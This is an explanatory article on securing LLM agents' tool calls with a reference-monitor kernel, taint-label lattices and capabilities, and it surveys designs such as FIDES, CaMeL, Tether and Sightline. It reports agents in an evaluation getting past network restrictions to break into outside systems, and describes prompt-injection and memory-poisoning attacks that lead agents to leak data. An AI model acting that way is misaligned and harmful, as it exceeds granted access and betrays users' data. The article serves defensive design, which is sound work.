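# Taint Labels, Capabilities and Policy Decisions on LLM Tool Calls

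## What the kernel decides, and why the model is not left to decide it

An LLM agent is a large language model that runs in a loop, where it can request calls to outside functions, or tools, and read their results. Tools do things like search a mailbox, open a file or send a message. A tool call is the model's request to run one named tool with given arguments, and it has no effect until software outside the model executes it. Many applications execute every call without checking it. A growing number of security designs add a kernel, a small trusted program that intercepts every proposed call and allows, denies or defers it. The term comes from operating systems, though an agent's kernel need not be part of one.

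Such kernels draw on two old ideas from computer security. Taint labels are attached to data and record who may read it and who may have influenced it. Capabilities are unforgeable permissions to perform certain actions on a named resource. A kernel usually applies several policies at once and must combine their results into a single decision.

### From a request to an action

Suppose that Ana asks her assistant to summarize Ben's project notes, which sit in her mailbox, and to mail the summary to Carla. The loop then runs like this:

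1. The application sends the model a list of messages (the developer's standing instructions, then Ana's request) together with a description of each available tool.
2. The model replies with a structured request: call `read_email`, with arguments that pick out Ben's message.
3. The application parses the request and runs the function against the mail server.
4. The application appends the result, which is the text of Ben's notes, to the list of messages and sends the whole list back to the model.
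5. The model requests `send_email`, with Carla's address and a summary as arguments. The application runs that too, and the model finishes with a line to Ana saying that the mail has gone.

OpenAI's *Function calling* describes much the same sequence for developers, with execution "on the application side". Anthropic's *How tool use works* says it more directly: "The model never runs anything on its own."

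Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, write the two halves of the loop as functions, which in plain notation come to this:

- model: (messages, tool descriptions) → a tool call or an answer
- tool: (state of the world, arguments) → (new state of the world, result)

The model's output changes nothing outside the conversation until a tool runs, so a check just before the tool runs can stop any action that goes through the agent loop. The simplest agent Costa and colleagues describe has no such check and makes every call the model requests. Their secured version first checks each call against a policy and aborts if the call violates it.

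### Why a retrieved email can cause a call

At each turn the application flattens the list of messages into one string. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes it as a continuous sequence in which only special markers separate the system's text, the user's words and the tools' output. Ben's notes therefore reach the model in the same string as Ana's request. If the notes contain a sentence instructing any assistant that handles them to include the current budget, nothing in the structure of the input prevents the model from treating that as part of its task. Its next output may be a call to open the budget file, followed by a call to mail the figures out.

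This is prompt injection, in which an attacker tries to steer an agent by placing text in data the agent reads. The attacker only has to get a message into Ana's mailbox, and needs no access to the model or to her account.

Models pick up some information about where text comes from, and *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) measured what they rely on. The researchers wrapped identical passages of web text in different role markers, then trained a simple classifier to tell from the model's internal activations which marker surrounded each token. Because only the markers differed, the classifier could learn only their effect on the activations. The researchers then applied it to an ordinary conversation about gardening in gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. Passages in the style of the model's own reasoning scored 85% as reasoning. The score was 83% with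 all the markers removed and 85% with the whole conversation marked as the user's words. Style, which an attacker controls, therefore mattered much more than the markers. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the classifier found the least confusion about roles to 70% where it found the most.

Training helps. In a separate test by Ye and colleagues, plain injections hidden in a web page succeeded at most 2% of the time against every model but one, while a variant built to exploit role confusion succeeded between 56% and 70% of the time. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) similarly concludes from the wider literature that training a model to rank instructions by source, or marking untrusted text so that the model recognizes it more easily, lowers the risk without removing it.

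Bhattarai and Vu (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, argue that better training cannot make a model fully separate commands from data. By their definition, a system separates the two if a trusted component outside the model classifies each input by the channel it came through and not by its wording, if it does so before anything executes, and if no input classed as data can trigger an operation reserved for commands. A model that reads one stream of tokens fails the first condition because it has only the wording to go on. Bhattarai and Vu conclude that for any separation learned from content alone, some text will cross it with non-zero probability. Their proof is only a sketch, and the probability may be very small, so the result cannot be used to predict how often a given agent will fail. But it does mean that the developer has no guarantee,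 which matters when an attacker can send as many emails as he likes.

Even a model that perfectly separated instructions from data would not be enough to secure an agent. Users often want an agent to follow instructions it finds in data, as when someone asks it to complete the tasks on a to-do list. And an agent that ignores every planted instruction can still copy a planted falsehood, such as a wrong account number, into the arguments of a legitimate call. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, several universities and other companies, makes both points and concludes that designers should treat the model as an untrusted component, much as an operating system treats the programs it runs. The paper objects to security that rests on the model alone, though it grants that defenses inside the model can substantially reduce successful attacks and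 that outside controls take engineering effort and make the agent somewhat less useful.

A second language model that monitors the first cannot supply the guarantee that the first lacks, because it also reads text that the attacker has shaped, and nobody can specify exactly which calls it will allow. A designer may still want one because it may well catch attacks that the first model misses.

### The reference monitor

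The US Air Force faced a version of this problem in 1972, when it wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer even though some of them might write hostile programs. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported an expert panel's recommendation that whenever a program refers to data, a device or another program, the system should check that reference against a list of what an external authority has authorized for the user it runs for. Anderson called this idea the reference monitor, and used "security kernel" for the software that implements it together with the related access controls. An agent poses a similar risk because it acts for Ana, with her access, while a stranger may be influencing its next action.

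Anderson attached three demands to the mechanism that does the checking.

**It must always be invoked.** If some programs can skip the check, they become part of the security apparatus and must meet the same standards as the monitor. This requirement is hard to satisfy with agents. Anthropic runs certain tools, such as web search, on its own servers, and the application usually learns of such a call only after it has finished, so a kernel inside the application cannot check the call beforehand. In July 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal evaluations broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although OpenAI had restricted their network access. The agents used a shared service for downloading software packages, which could make outside requests on their behalf. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* classes this as a failure to mediate every path, because the restriction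 covered direct connections but not the indirect one through the shared service.

**The monitor must be tamper-proof.** An attacker who can alter the monitor or its list of permissions doesn't need to get past it. In an agent, tools must therefore not be able to write to the kernel's policies or labels. Any other store that the system treats as trusted is open to the same danger. For example, one attack on ChatGPT's macOS app used an untrusted document or website to plant instructions in the app's long-term memory, and the app then sent the user's later conversations to the attacker's server.

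**The monitor must be small enough to verify.** Unless people can analyse and test it completely, they have no grounds for believing that it works. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (Anderson, 1972) goes further and equates this requirement with being capable of proof. A large language model cannot be analysed and tested completely, which is another reason not to use one as the monitor.

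Anderson's example of failure was GCOS III, a commercial operating system of the time. The hardware kept each user's program within its own area of memory, but the operating system suspended that check while it worked on the user's behalf. Even if the operating system itself counted as the monitor, its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to verify, and testers had already broken into it several times.

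Bhattarai and Vu apply the scheme to agents by splitting each action into three phases. The model proposes an action from a fixed list. A deterministic checker, with no language model in it, decides whether to allow the action. If it does, a trusted adapter turns the proposal into a real call. They caution that the checker can stop actions the policy forbids, but an email that Ana has permission to send can still be wrong or harmful. The checker also enforces the policy as written, which may not be the policy that Ana or her employer had in mind.

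### The two questions

When the model proposes a call, the kernel has two things to find out: what influenced this call, and who authorized it?

The question of influence concerns the data that the agent has read, and Costa and colleagues give one rule for trust and one for secrecy. The trust rule allows a call with real consequences only if no untrusted data influenced it. The secrecy rule allows a call that sends information out only if every recipient is permitted to read that information. The secrecy rule alone would not stop an attacker from causing a call, but it would limit what the attacker could get out of one. A kernel tracks trust and secrecy with taint labels, which it arranges in a lattice so that it can compare and combine them.

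Authorization does not depend on what the agent has read. Anderson's design already had a separate mechanism for it, specifying what each user may do. In an agent's kernel, capabilities can do this. The kernel holds them outside the model's context, so text in an email cannot create one.

Neither answer can replace the other. If the model misreads Ana's request and addresses the mail to the wrong colleague, all the data involved may be trustworthy and the colleague may be entitled to read it, yet Ana never authorized the message. If Ana did authorize a mail to Carla, but a sentence planted in the notes shaped its contents, the grant is valid and only a record of influence reveals the problem.

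### Ana's request in full

Ana's assistant has three tools. It can read her mail with `read_email`, open shared documents with `read_file`, and send messages with `send_email`, which is the only one of the three that lets data out. Two items are within its reach:

| Item | Tool that reads it | Who may read it | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben's project notes | `read_email` | Ana, Ben and Carla | untrusted |
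| The budget file | `read_file` | Ana and Ben | trusted |

Ben's notes are labelled untrusted because they arrived by email and may include passages he pasted from elsewhere, so the kernel cannot verify who wrote each line. The label is not a judgment of Ben himself. Fewer people are allowed to see the budget, but there is good reason to rely on its contents. Secrecy and trust vary independently, and neither item is safer in every respect.

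Ana has asked for one thing only, a summary of the notes sent to Carla. Depending on what the agent reads and what the model makes of it, any of these calls might reach the kernel:

- The agent reads the notes and proposes to mail a summary to Carla.
- The agent reads the notes and then the budget, and proposes to mail a summary to Carla.
- The agent reads both, and proposes to mail the summary to Ben.
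- The agent reads only the budget, and proposes to mail its figures to Carla.
- The agent reads the notes and proposes to mail a summary to an address that appears nowhere except in the notes.

The first call is exactly what Ana wanted, but untrusted text was already in the context when the model wrote it. The same was true in the last case, so a kernel that checked only for untrusted text in the context would have to allow both calls or block both. The second call is difficult because the summary might contain no figures from the budget, and the kernel can't reliably detect whether it does.

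## Taint labels and the lattice they form

After Ana's agent has read Ben's notes and the budget, the kernel cannot determine which of them a summary draws on, but it must still label the summary. The label's confidentiality part records who may read the data, and its integrity part records who may have influenced it. The kernel must compare labels to decide whether data may go to a given place, and combine them to label anything made from several inputs. A lattice is a set of labels on which both operations are always defined.

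### Comparing and combining

Write a ≤ b if data with label a may flow to a place with label b. Higher labels are more restricted, so data may move up the order but never down. The relation is a partial order if it meets three conditions:

- a ≤ a for every label (reflexivity).
- If a ≤ b and b ≤ c, then a ≤ c (transitivity).
- If a ≤ b and b ≤ a, then a and b are the same label (antisymmetry).

The order is partial because some pairs may be incomparable, with no flow permitted in either direction. Four further terms describe its structure:

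- The **join** of a and b, written a ⊔ b, is their least upper bound. Both a and b lie at or below it, and it lies at or below every other label of which that is true. Data derived from both sources gets this label, which respects the restrictions on each source and adds no others.
- The **meet**, written a ⊓ b, is the greatest lower bound. It is the most restricted label that data can have and still be free to flow both to a place labelled a and to a place labelled b.
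- The **bottom** lies below every other label. Data with this label may go anywhere.
- The **top** lies above every other label. Any data may flow into a place with this label, but data that has it can go nowhere lower.

A lattice is a partially ordered set in which every two elements have a join and a meet.

### Why the labels should form a lattice

Denning (1976), in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, derived these properties by requiring the flow rules to be consistent. If the rules let a program move information through a series of flows, they should also permit the direct flow that has the same effect. Otherwise a program could achieve a forbidden flow through a series of permitted ones.

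Transitivity holds because a program that may copy a value from a to b, and then from b to c, can move it from a to c. Reflexivity holds because copying a value onto itself changes nothing. Antisymmetry only removes duplicates, since two labels that permit flows to each other are interchangeable. Denning also assumes a finite set of labels, as any practical system has, and a bottom label, which suits constants.

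When data is combined, the label of the result is the least upper bound of the input labels, for two reasons. First, it must be an upper bound, meaning each input must be allowed to flow to it. If the rules let a program store a + b in c but not a alone, the program could set b to zero and get a into c anyway. Second, it is the least upper bound because if a and b may each flow to c, anything computed from them may too, since a program could copy both to places with c's label and do the computation there.

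Both transitivity and the second step can be too permissive for some purposes. Under the second step, anyone who may hold a list of names and a list of salaries may also hold the table that pairs them, even if the employer considers the pairing more sensitive than either list. *Lattice-Based Access Control Models* (Sandhu, 1993) gives a case where transitivity is unwelcome. An organization may want to let secret data flow to a process that removes the sensitive parts, and let that process's output flow to the public, without letting secret data flow to the public directly. Designers usually treat such arrangements as exceptions outside the lattice.

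Without a least upper bound, the kernel would have no single right label for derived data. Suppose a company uses four labels: sales, payroll, audit and board. Sales and payroll data may each flow to audit and to board, but no other flows between different labels are permitted. Audit and board are then both upper bounds for a report based on sales and payroll figures, and neither is below the other. The audit label would keep the report from the board and the board label would keep it from the auditors, so either choice blocks a flow that the policy was meant to allow.

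The remedy is to add a label for "sales and payroll" below both audit and board. *On the Derivation of Lattice Structured Information Flow Policies* (Denning, Denning and Graham, 1976) showed that this repair is always possible if the policy is finite, reflexive and transitive. The method replaces each label with the set of labels that may flow into it, then orders these sets by inclusion. Here sales becomes {sales}, payroll becomes {payroll}, audit becomes {sales, payroll, audit} and board becomes {sales, payroll, board}. The method then adds the missing sets, which here are {sales, payroll}, an empty set at the bottom and a full set at the top. The flows between the original labels do not change. In the paper's worked example, a policy with ten labels needed only four extra sets.

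An administrator can also break a lattice by deleting labels that nobody seems to use. Sandhu shows that an arbitrary selection of labels from a lattice need not form a lattice. He also reports, however, a military scheme in which the labels in use did form one. Its four levels of secrecy and eight project categories allow 1,024 labels, of which only 21 were in use.

### Two levels of secrecy and two of trust

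The simplest confidentiality lattice has two points, with public below secret, and the simplest integrity lattice has trusted below untrusted. Untrusted is the higher label because data with a higher label may flow to fewer places. Writing trusted data to an untrusted scratch file does no harm, but untrusted data should stay out of places that people or programs rely on.

A kernel that cares about both properties uses the product of the two lattices. Each label is then a pair, and one pair lies below another only if it does so in both parts. The join also works part by part. This gives four labels:

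| Label | Example | May flow to |
|---|---|---|
| trusted, public | Ana's own request | all four labels |
| trusted, secret | the budget file | its own label; untrusted, secret |
| untrusted, public | a web page | its own label; untrusted, public's only superior: untrusted, secret |
| untrusted, secret | Ben's notes | its own label only |

The budget and the web page are incomparable because the budget is more secret and the web page is less trustworthy. Their join is untrusted and secret, which is more restricted than either. The same construction works for more properties. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026), a monitor for agents that run shell commands, defines its rules for a product of any number of lattices, so adding a property leaves the rules and proofs unchanged. Costa and colleagues add a part for the type of a value, since a yes or no carries less information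 than free text.

### Bell–LaPadula and Biba

Security researchers first treated secrecy and integrity as separate problems, with rules that ran in opposite directions. The Bell–LaPadula model, from the 1970s, deals with secrecy. In Sandhu's restatement, every running program has a label, and two rules apply:

- A program may read an object only if the program's label is at least as high as the object's.
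- A program may write to an object only if the program's label is no higher than the object's.

People often shorten these to "no read up" and "no write down". The write rule guards against untrustworthy programs. In Sandhu's example, Tom lets Dick, but not Harry, read a private file. Dick uses a text editor that Harry wrote, and the editor quietly copies the file to a place where Harry can open it. A list of who may open Tom's file does not prevent the copy. If Tom and Dick work at the secret level and Harry does not, the write rule does prevent it, because an editor running at the secret level cannot write to a file that Harry may read. An agent that follows a planted instruction is much like Harry's editor. The write rule has no effect if Harry also holds a secret clearance, since it only controls flows between different labels.

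Bell–LaPadula lets a program with a low label write to a secret file, which may corrupt it. The Biba model guards against such corruption by putting high integrity at the top and reversing both rules. A program may read only data of at least its own integrity and write only to objects of equal or lower integrity, so data can flow down to less reliable places but not up.

Sandhu points out that "top" and "bottom" are only conventions. Inverting the integrity order, so that low integrity is at the top, turns Biba's rules into the Bell–LaPadula rules. Because of this duality, a kernel needs only one test, whether a ≤ b, for both secrecy and integrity.

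The secrecy and integrity parts of the label must stay separate, however. If a single scale covered both, Bell–LaPadula would forbid every downward flow and Biba every upward one, so data could never leave its own level. Real systems also need combinations that a single scale cannot express. In a commercial data processing scheme that Sandhu describes, system programs have the highest integrity and the audit trail has the highest confidentiality.

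*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) uses a chain of three labels to apply the "no write down" rule to personal agents. External destinations are at the bottom, the agent's working memory is in the middle, and the user's sensitive records are at the top. The paper's definitions give the memory the middle label after it has read a sensitive record, but the paper's join rule would give it the top one. This discrepancy does not affect the main conclusion, because a write to an external destination breaks the "no write down" rule from either label. Such a write can go ahead only if a separate check finds that the content reveals nothing sensitive.

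### Sets of readers and writers

Two levels of secrecy are too coarse for Ana's office, because the notes and the budget are both secret but Carla may read only one of them. Costa and colleagues describe a finer lattice in which the confidentiality label is the set of people who may read the data. Removing readers makes a label more restrictive, so the set of everyone is at the bottom of the lattice and the empty set is at the top.

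The join in this lattice is set intersection, because only a person who may read both sources may read something derived from both. For text derived from the notes and the budget, the calculation is:

- readers: {Ana, Ben, Carla} ∩ {Ana, Ben} = {Ana, Ben}
- trust: untrusted ⊔ trusted = untrusted

The combined label is therefore "readers Ana and Ben, untrusted". Its readers come from the budget and its lack of trust comes from the notes, so it differs from the label of either source. It applies whether or not any budget figure ends up in the text, so Carla loses access even to a summary that uses only the notes.

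Intersections can shrink quickly. If the agent also used a file that only Carla may read, no one could read the combined text, even though each source had at least one reader.

A lattice of writers can describe integrity in the same detail. Each label is the set of people who could have contributed to the data, and a larger set is more restrictive. The join is set union, since anyone who could have shaped either source could have shaped the result. Suppose the kernel had a record that only Ben and a supplier could have written the notes, and that only Ana could edit the budget. Text derived from both would have the writers Ana, Ben and the supplier. The kernel has no such list for Ben's actual notes, so they keep the plain label "untrusted".

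### Labels that record their owners

A set of readers does not record who imposed a restriction or who could reverse it. Once the kernel has computed {Ana, Ben}, the label does not show who excluded Carla. Military systems can leave decisions about restrictions to a central authority, but many organizations and their software have no authority that everyone accepts.

Myers and Liskov (1997), in *A Decentralized Model for Information Flow Control*, addressed this problem of mutual distrust. In their decentralized label model, each owner of the data states its own set of readers, and the label keeps these statements apart. Suppose that Ben owns the notes and Ana owns the budget. Text derived from both has this label:

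- Ben permits Ana, Ben and Carla.
- Ana permits Ana and Ben.

A person may read the text only if every owner permits it, so the readers are again Ana and Ben. But the label now shows that Ana is the one excluding Carla. If Ana adds Carla to her own statement, Carla may read the text. Ben cannot change Ana's statement, because owners may relax only their own part of the label. In *Protecting Privacy Using the Decentralized Label Model*, Myers and Liskov present this as an improvement on earlier multilevel models, which gave users less fine-grained control over relaxing labels and sharing data. When an agent mixes data from several colleagues or companies, the label shows whose consent is missing. However, the label is longer, and the owner of each item has to be established.

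### Tracking needs only joins

A kernel that tracks influence uses a join to combine labels whenever data is combined. It doesn't need meets, and Costa and colleagues note that their system never uses them. A structure with joins but not necessarily meets is a join semilattice. The distinction matters little for a finite set of labels with a bottom, because the meets then exist too, as Denning shows.

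Meets would be useful if data had to go to several places at once, as in a mail to Ben and Carla. A place that only Ben can read has the label {Ben}, and one that only Carla can read has the label {Carla}. In the readers lattice the meet is set union, here {Ben, Carla}. The budget's readers are Ana and Ben but not Carla, so the mail may not include the budget. The kernel gets the same result by checking Ben and Carla one after the other.

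### Data that arrives without a label

All of this assumes that data already has a label, but many tools return unlabelled data. The simplest solution is a default label. In Tether, an administrator writes patterns that assign labels to files and network addresses. An item that matches several patterns gets the join of their labels, and an item that matches none gets a default that the administrator has chosen. In the paper's running example, the default is public, which lets work continue but leaves a sensitive file unprotected if no pattern covers it.

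The cautious alternative is to give unlabelled data the top label, which permits no readers and assigns no trust. This is safe because the true label cannot be any higher, but joining the top label with any other label gives the top label again. If Ana's agent read the budget and then an unlabelled calendar entry, the combined label would permit no readers. Learning later that the calendar entry was harmless would not help, because the budget's original label, trusted and readable by Ana and Ben, could not be recovered from the combined label.

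Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026), in *APPA*, a system that checks agents' tool calls, propose partial labels instead. A partial label has two components: the join of all the labels that the system knows, and a list of the sources whose labels it does not know. (The paper draws the order the other way up, so its meet is Denning's join.) When data comes together, the system joins the known labels and merges the lists. After the budget and the calendar entry, the partial label would be:

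- known: readers Ana and Ben, trusted
- unresolved: the calendar entry

The unresolved source has no position in the order, not even between trusted and untrusted, because it may turn out to be either. The system looks for the missing label only when a check depends on it. A mail to Carla fails on the known part alone, since no further information can add a reader. A mail to Ben passes on the known part, so the answer depends on the calendar entry. If a registered procedure, which the paper calls a cast, finds that Ben may read the entry, the mail meets the secrecy rule. If it finds that he may not, or if no such procedure exists, the system denies the call.

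If the system has no way to find a missing label, partial labels are as strict as the worst-case default at any check that needs that label. Their advantage is that they preserve what the system already knew and identify each source it still has to resolve. They also preserve safety if every cast returns a label at least as restricted as the true one. Kravchenko and colleagues prove that, under this condition, any check that passes with partial labels would also have passed with complete labels from the start. A cast that returns too permissive a label can allow a call that complete labels would have stopped, though a preset limit bounds how permissive the returned label can be.

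## How labels spread as the agent works

A label on Ben's notes protects them only if it follows their contents into the model, into the next tool call, and into anything that call writes. Costa and colleagues give rules for this in FIDES, the secured agent they built at Microsoft. The rules are so cautious that an agent can quickly lose permission to do useful work, and several later designs try to limit that loss.

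### One turn of the loop

FIDES labels the messages in the conversation, the calls that the model requests, each argument of a call, and the stored data that tools read and write. The developer's instructions and Ana's request normally start at the bottom of the lattice, which means trusted and readable by everyone. Labels then spread as follows:

1. The kernel adds each new message to the conversation and joins its label to the context label, which is the join of the labels of everything the model has read so far in the run.
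2. The kernel sends the conversation to the model. The reply gets the context label, joined with the label of the tool descriptions (normally the bottom label, which changes nothing).
3. If the reply requests a tool call, the call and each of its arguments take the reply's label. The kernel then checks them against the policy.
4. The tool runs, and the kernel computes a label for the result. Anything the tool wrote to storage gets the same label.
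5. The result becomes a new message, and the loop returns to step 1.

The label in step 4 comes from this formula:

label(result) = label(call) ⊔ label(argument 1) ⊔ … ⊔ label(argument n) ⊔ label(all data the tool may have read)

The formula includes the labels of the call and its arguments because the choice of call affects what the tool returns. If text in Ben's notes leads the model to search the mailbox for a particular phrase, the author of that text has partly chosen the search results, even if every message found is reliable. The formula also depends on someone supplying a correct list of what each tool may read and write.

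Step 2 is the coarsest because a language model, unlike an ordinary program, has no code that shows which inputs a result depends on. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls the spread of labels through a model an open problem and concludes that, for now, designers can only assume that the output carries every label on the input.

Suppose that Ana's agent reads the notes and then the budget:

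| New message | Its label | Context label afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's request | everyone; trusted | everyone; trusted |
| Ben's notes | Ana, Ben, Carla; untrusted | Ana, Ben, Carla; untrusted |
| The budget | Ana, Ben; untrusted | Ana, Ben; untrusted |

The budget file is trusted, but the message that carries its contents is untrusted because the model had already read the notes when it asked to open the file. The stored file is still labeled trusted.

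FIDES can also label each field of a tool's result separately. For an email, it might label the arrival time recorded by the mail server as trusted and the body as untrusted. But this distinction is lost once both fields enter the conversation, because the conversation has only one context label.

### Label creep

Even a summary that draws only on Ben's notes now gets the context label, so the secrecy rule blocks the agent from mailing it to Carla. The rule would have allowed the same summary if the agent had never opened the budget. Reading more data later can't lift the block, because a join never removes a restriction.

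This is label creep. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) describes it as labels that only rise as they spread, making the system steadily less useful. Trust labels creep in the same way, and sooner in Ana's case. After one email the context is untrusted, and the trust rule then blocks every call with real consequences, including the one to send the email Ana asked for.

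The problem of labels drifting upward is older than the lattice model. In 1969 Clark Weissman introduced the high-water mark rule for ADEPT-50, a time-sharing computer system. A user could open any object below his own security level, but the system then relabelled the object to match the highest level he had open, so objects' labels tended to rise over time. If someone writing a confidential document looked up a word in an unclassified dictionary, the dictionary became confidential. If a colleague then used it to check the spelling of a secret report, the dictionary became secret.

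A context label is a high-water mark for one run of an agent. Unlike Weissman's rule, FIDES doesn't change a file's label when the agent reads the file. However, if the agent both reads and updates a file, such as its own working notes, the file's label can rise over time, as the dictionary's did. The counterpart for integrity is the low-water mark, an extension of the Biba model in which a program that reads less trustworthy data drops to that data's integrity level.

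Older systems limited label creep by analysing code precisely, dividing programs into small compartments, or deliberately relaxing labels. Designers can't analyse a language model that precisely, so they have looked for other ways to keep labels low.

### Keeping data out of the context

The context label rises only when the model reads something, so one remedy is to let the model handle data without reading it. Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed dividing the work between two models and an ordinary program. A privileged model takes the user's request and can ask for tools. A quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools. The program, which Willison calls the controller, runs the tools and gives the privileged model only names in place of untrusted text. Ana's request would run like this:

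1. The privileged model asks the controller to fetch Ben's message and store it as $VAR1.
2. The privileged model asks for a summary of $VAR1. The controller passes the real text to the quarantined model and stores the answer as $VAR2.
3. The privileged model asks the controller to mail $VAR2 to Carla.

An instruction hidden in the notes may spoil the summary, but it never reaches the privileged model, which requests the tools. This holds only if the controller never passes free text from the quarantined model to the privileged one. Willison allows an exception for output that the controller can verify, such as a choice from a fixed list of categories.

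He called his own solution "pretty bad". It makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single mistake that lets text through undoes the protection. The summary may also contain a message for its human reader, such as a request to paste private data into a website.

Willison later pointed to CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind, as a much more developed version of the idea. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) describes CaMeL's privileged model as turning the user's request into a program and never reading the values the program produces. CaMeL also tags each value with its source and permitted recipients. Separate rules for each tool check these tags, so the protection depends on every rule being correct.

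FIDES hides data more selectively, using two operations called HIDE and EXPAND. HIDE checks each field of a tool result. If the field's label is at or below the context label, the field stays visible, since reading it would not raise the context label. Otherwise, HIDE stores the value and its label in a new variable, and the model receives only the variable's name. Just before a call runs, EXPAND replaces each variable name in the arguments with the stored value and its label.

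The parts of a call can therefore have different labels. Suppose that Ana's agent has fetched both the notes and the budget, and that an isolated model has summarized the notes alone. The proposed mail to Carla then looks like this:

| Part of the call | Source | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The decision to send | main model's context | everyone; trusted |
| Recipient | Ana's request | everyone; trusted |
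| Body | summary of the notes | Ana, Ben, Carla; untrusted |

The budget stays unread in its own variable and doesn't affect these labels, so Carla may receive the summary. A policy can also require a trusted decision and a trusted recipient while accepting untrusted text in the body. Ana's intended mail passes that policy, but a mail to an address taken from the notes fails because the address would have the notes' label. If the isolated model had summarized the notes and the budget together, the summary would have had the label of both, and the mail to Carla would rightly have failed.

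Hiding data works best when the model can choose its calls without knowing what the data contains. Costa and colleagues call a task data independent if the same sequence of calls and the same final response would solve it whatever the stored data is. Forwarding Ben's notes to Carla is data independent, but working through a to-do list is not, since the entries determine what to do next. For tasks that depend on the data, FIDES offers `inspect`, which puts a variable's contents into the context and raises the context label accordingly. It also offers `query_llm`, which asks an isolated model a question about the variable and can limit the answer to a fixed format. A policy may accept a yes or no derived from untrusted text, because an attacker can convey at most one bit that way.

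*Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) relaxes Willison's ban on tools for the quarantined model. Its system, ELBA, uses a programming library that keeps a running label for everything a computation has read. The main model can start a second agent that has tools, and once that agent reads untrusted data, its label limits which tools it can call. The second agent's result comes back labeled, and the main model cannot read it without raising its own label. This design lets the second agent look things up for itself, but the policy must cover its calls too.

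### Following files separately

An agent that runs shell commands often moves files without reading them. Tether, the monitor by Sistla and colleagues, takes advantage of this by keeping one label for the agent's context and another for each stored resource. Its main rules are these:

| Action | Context label | Label of the stored data |
|---|---|---|
| Read a file | joined with the file's label | unchanged |
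| Write to a file from the context | unchanged | file's old label ⊔ context label |
| Copy one file to another | unchanged | destination takes the source's label |
| Combine several files into one | unchanged | destination takes the join of their labels |
| Download to a file | unchanged | file takes the network source's label |
| Upload a file, or send data from the context | unchanged | unchanged |
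| Delete a file | unchanged | reset to the bottom label |

For copies, combined files and downloads, Tether also joins in a label for the folder that receives the file. An upload changes no labels because the policy checks the existing labels beforehand.

The paper's running example has a sensitive inventory called `servers.csv` and a harmless status report. The agent uploads the report to GitHub's servers, and Tether allows it. The agent then copies the inventory over the report and repeats the same upload command. Tether now denies it, because the report has the inventory's label. Passing the data through several temporary files first would not change the decision, since each copy gets the label too. The agent never read the inventory, so its context label stays public and it can still upload other public files.

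The gain ends as soon as the agent reads something sensitive. The upload rule in the paper's sample policy checks the join of the context label and the file's label, so after that read the agent can upload files, even public ones, only to approved hosts. This is stricter than many tasks require, but it prevents the agent from signalling what it has read by choosing which public files to upload.

Label creep also returns inside programs, because Tether observes which files a program reads and writes but not how the program uses them. If a script reads `a.txt` and then writes `b.txt`, Tether treats `b.txt` as derived from `a.txt`, even if what the script wrote didn't depend on `a.txt`. If the script prints anything to the terminal, Tether counts every file the script had read as read by the agent, because the output enters the model's context.

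### Estimating which inputs mattered

If the model has to read both the notes and the budget, the remaining option is to find out which of them influenced its output. Siddiqui and colleagues, as summarized by Costa and colleagues, proposed a method that identifies the messages that influenced a reply and then generates the reply again from those messages alone. The new reply is about as useful as the old one, and its label can leave out the dropped messages. For Ana, the method might show that the budget made no difference and produce a summary that Carla may read.

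Generating the reply again is safer than relabelling the first one, because none of the new words can come from a dropped message. But the choice of which messages to keep still depended on all of them. Shim and colleagues add that the method only computes labels, so something else has to enforce them.

*Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) keeps the original reply and uses the model's attention to estimate which inputs the reply used. Attention is how a transformer, the standard design for language models, moves information between positions in a text. The paper proves that a small change to an input can affect the output only along paths of attention, so it has no effect if no later position attends to that input.

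In practice, a model attends at least a little to every input, and the amount of attention alone is a poor guide to whether the model uses that input. A model can attend heavily to a passage without using it, or depend on a passage it barely attends to. In one constructed example, the attention to an input was about two billionths, yet changing that input would have reversed the output. The measured cases were much less extreme, and every input that Qwen3-8B, an open model, used got substantial attention somewhere in the model.

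The more obvious tests of whether an input influenced the reply can also fail. Removing the input to see whether the reply changes does not work if the same content appears twice, because the model can still use the other copy. Measuring how sensitive the reply is to small changes in the input fails when the model gives one answer nearly all the probability, because the measured sensitivity is close to zero even if the input decided that answer.

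Sightline instead learns what a used input looks like:

1. It runs the model once over the recorded prompt and reply.
2. For each input, it records how strongly the reply attended to it in every attention head, one of the many units that compute attention in parallel. For Qwen3-8B this gives 3,456 numbers per input.
3. A logistic regression, trained on calls for which the answer is known, turns these numbers into one score.
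4. If the score reaches a threshold, the input keeps its label in the output. Otherwise Sightline drops the label.

For closed models, whose attention nobody outside can observe, an open model can process the same recorded text with similar accuracy.

The threshold comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method for limiting error rates. The researchers take n groups of example calls, each from a family of related code repositories, and draw one input from each group that the output really used. They sort these inputs' scores and set the threshold at the k-th lowest, where k = ⌊α(n + 1)⌋ and α is the miss rate they accept. With 1,000 groups and α = 1%, k is 10. If a new input comes from the same kind of source, its score is equally likely to have any rank among the 1,001 scores, so its chance of falling below the tenth lowest is at most 10/1,001, or just under 1%.

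With this threshold, Sightline removed 43.9–65.6% of the unnecessary labels on unseen programs, depending on the model. Only 12–14% of the inputs to those programs went unused, so the cautious rule was right about most of them. Three other language models provided the reference answers by judging whether each reply reflected each input. The researchers also planted unique values in some inputs, and Sightline detected all 476 cases in which the reply repeated one.

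A further test replayed tool calls from AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt injection attacks on agents, with an accepted miss rate of 5%. Sightline removed 50.0% of the label creep, with a measured miss rate of 3.9% per episode. A policy that blocked consequential calls with untrusted labels still stopped all 34 attack calls. With so few attack calls, a method that let several percent through could easily have produced the same result.

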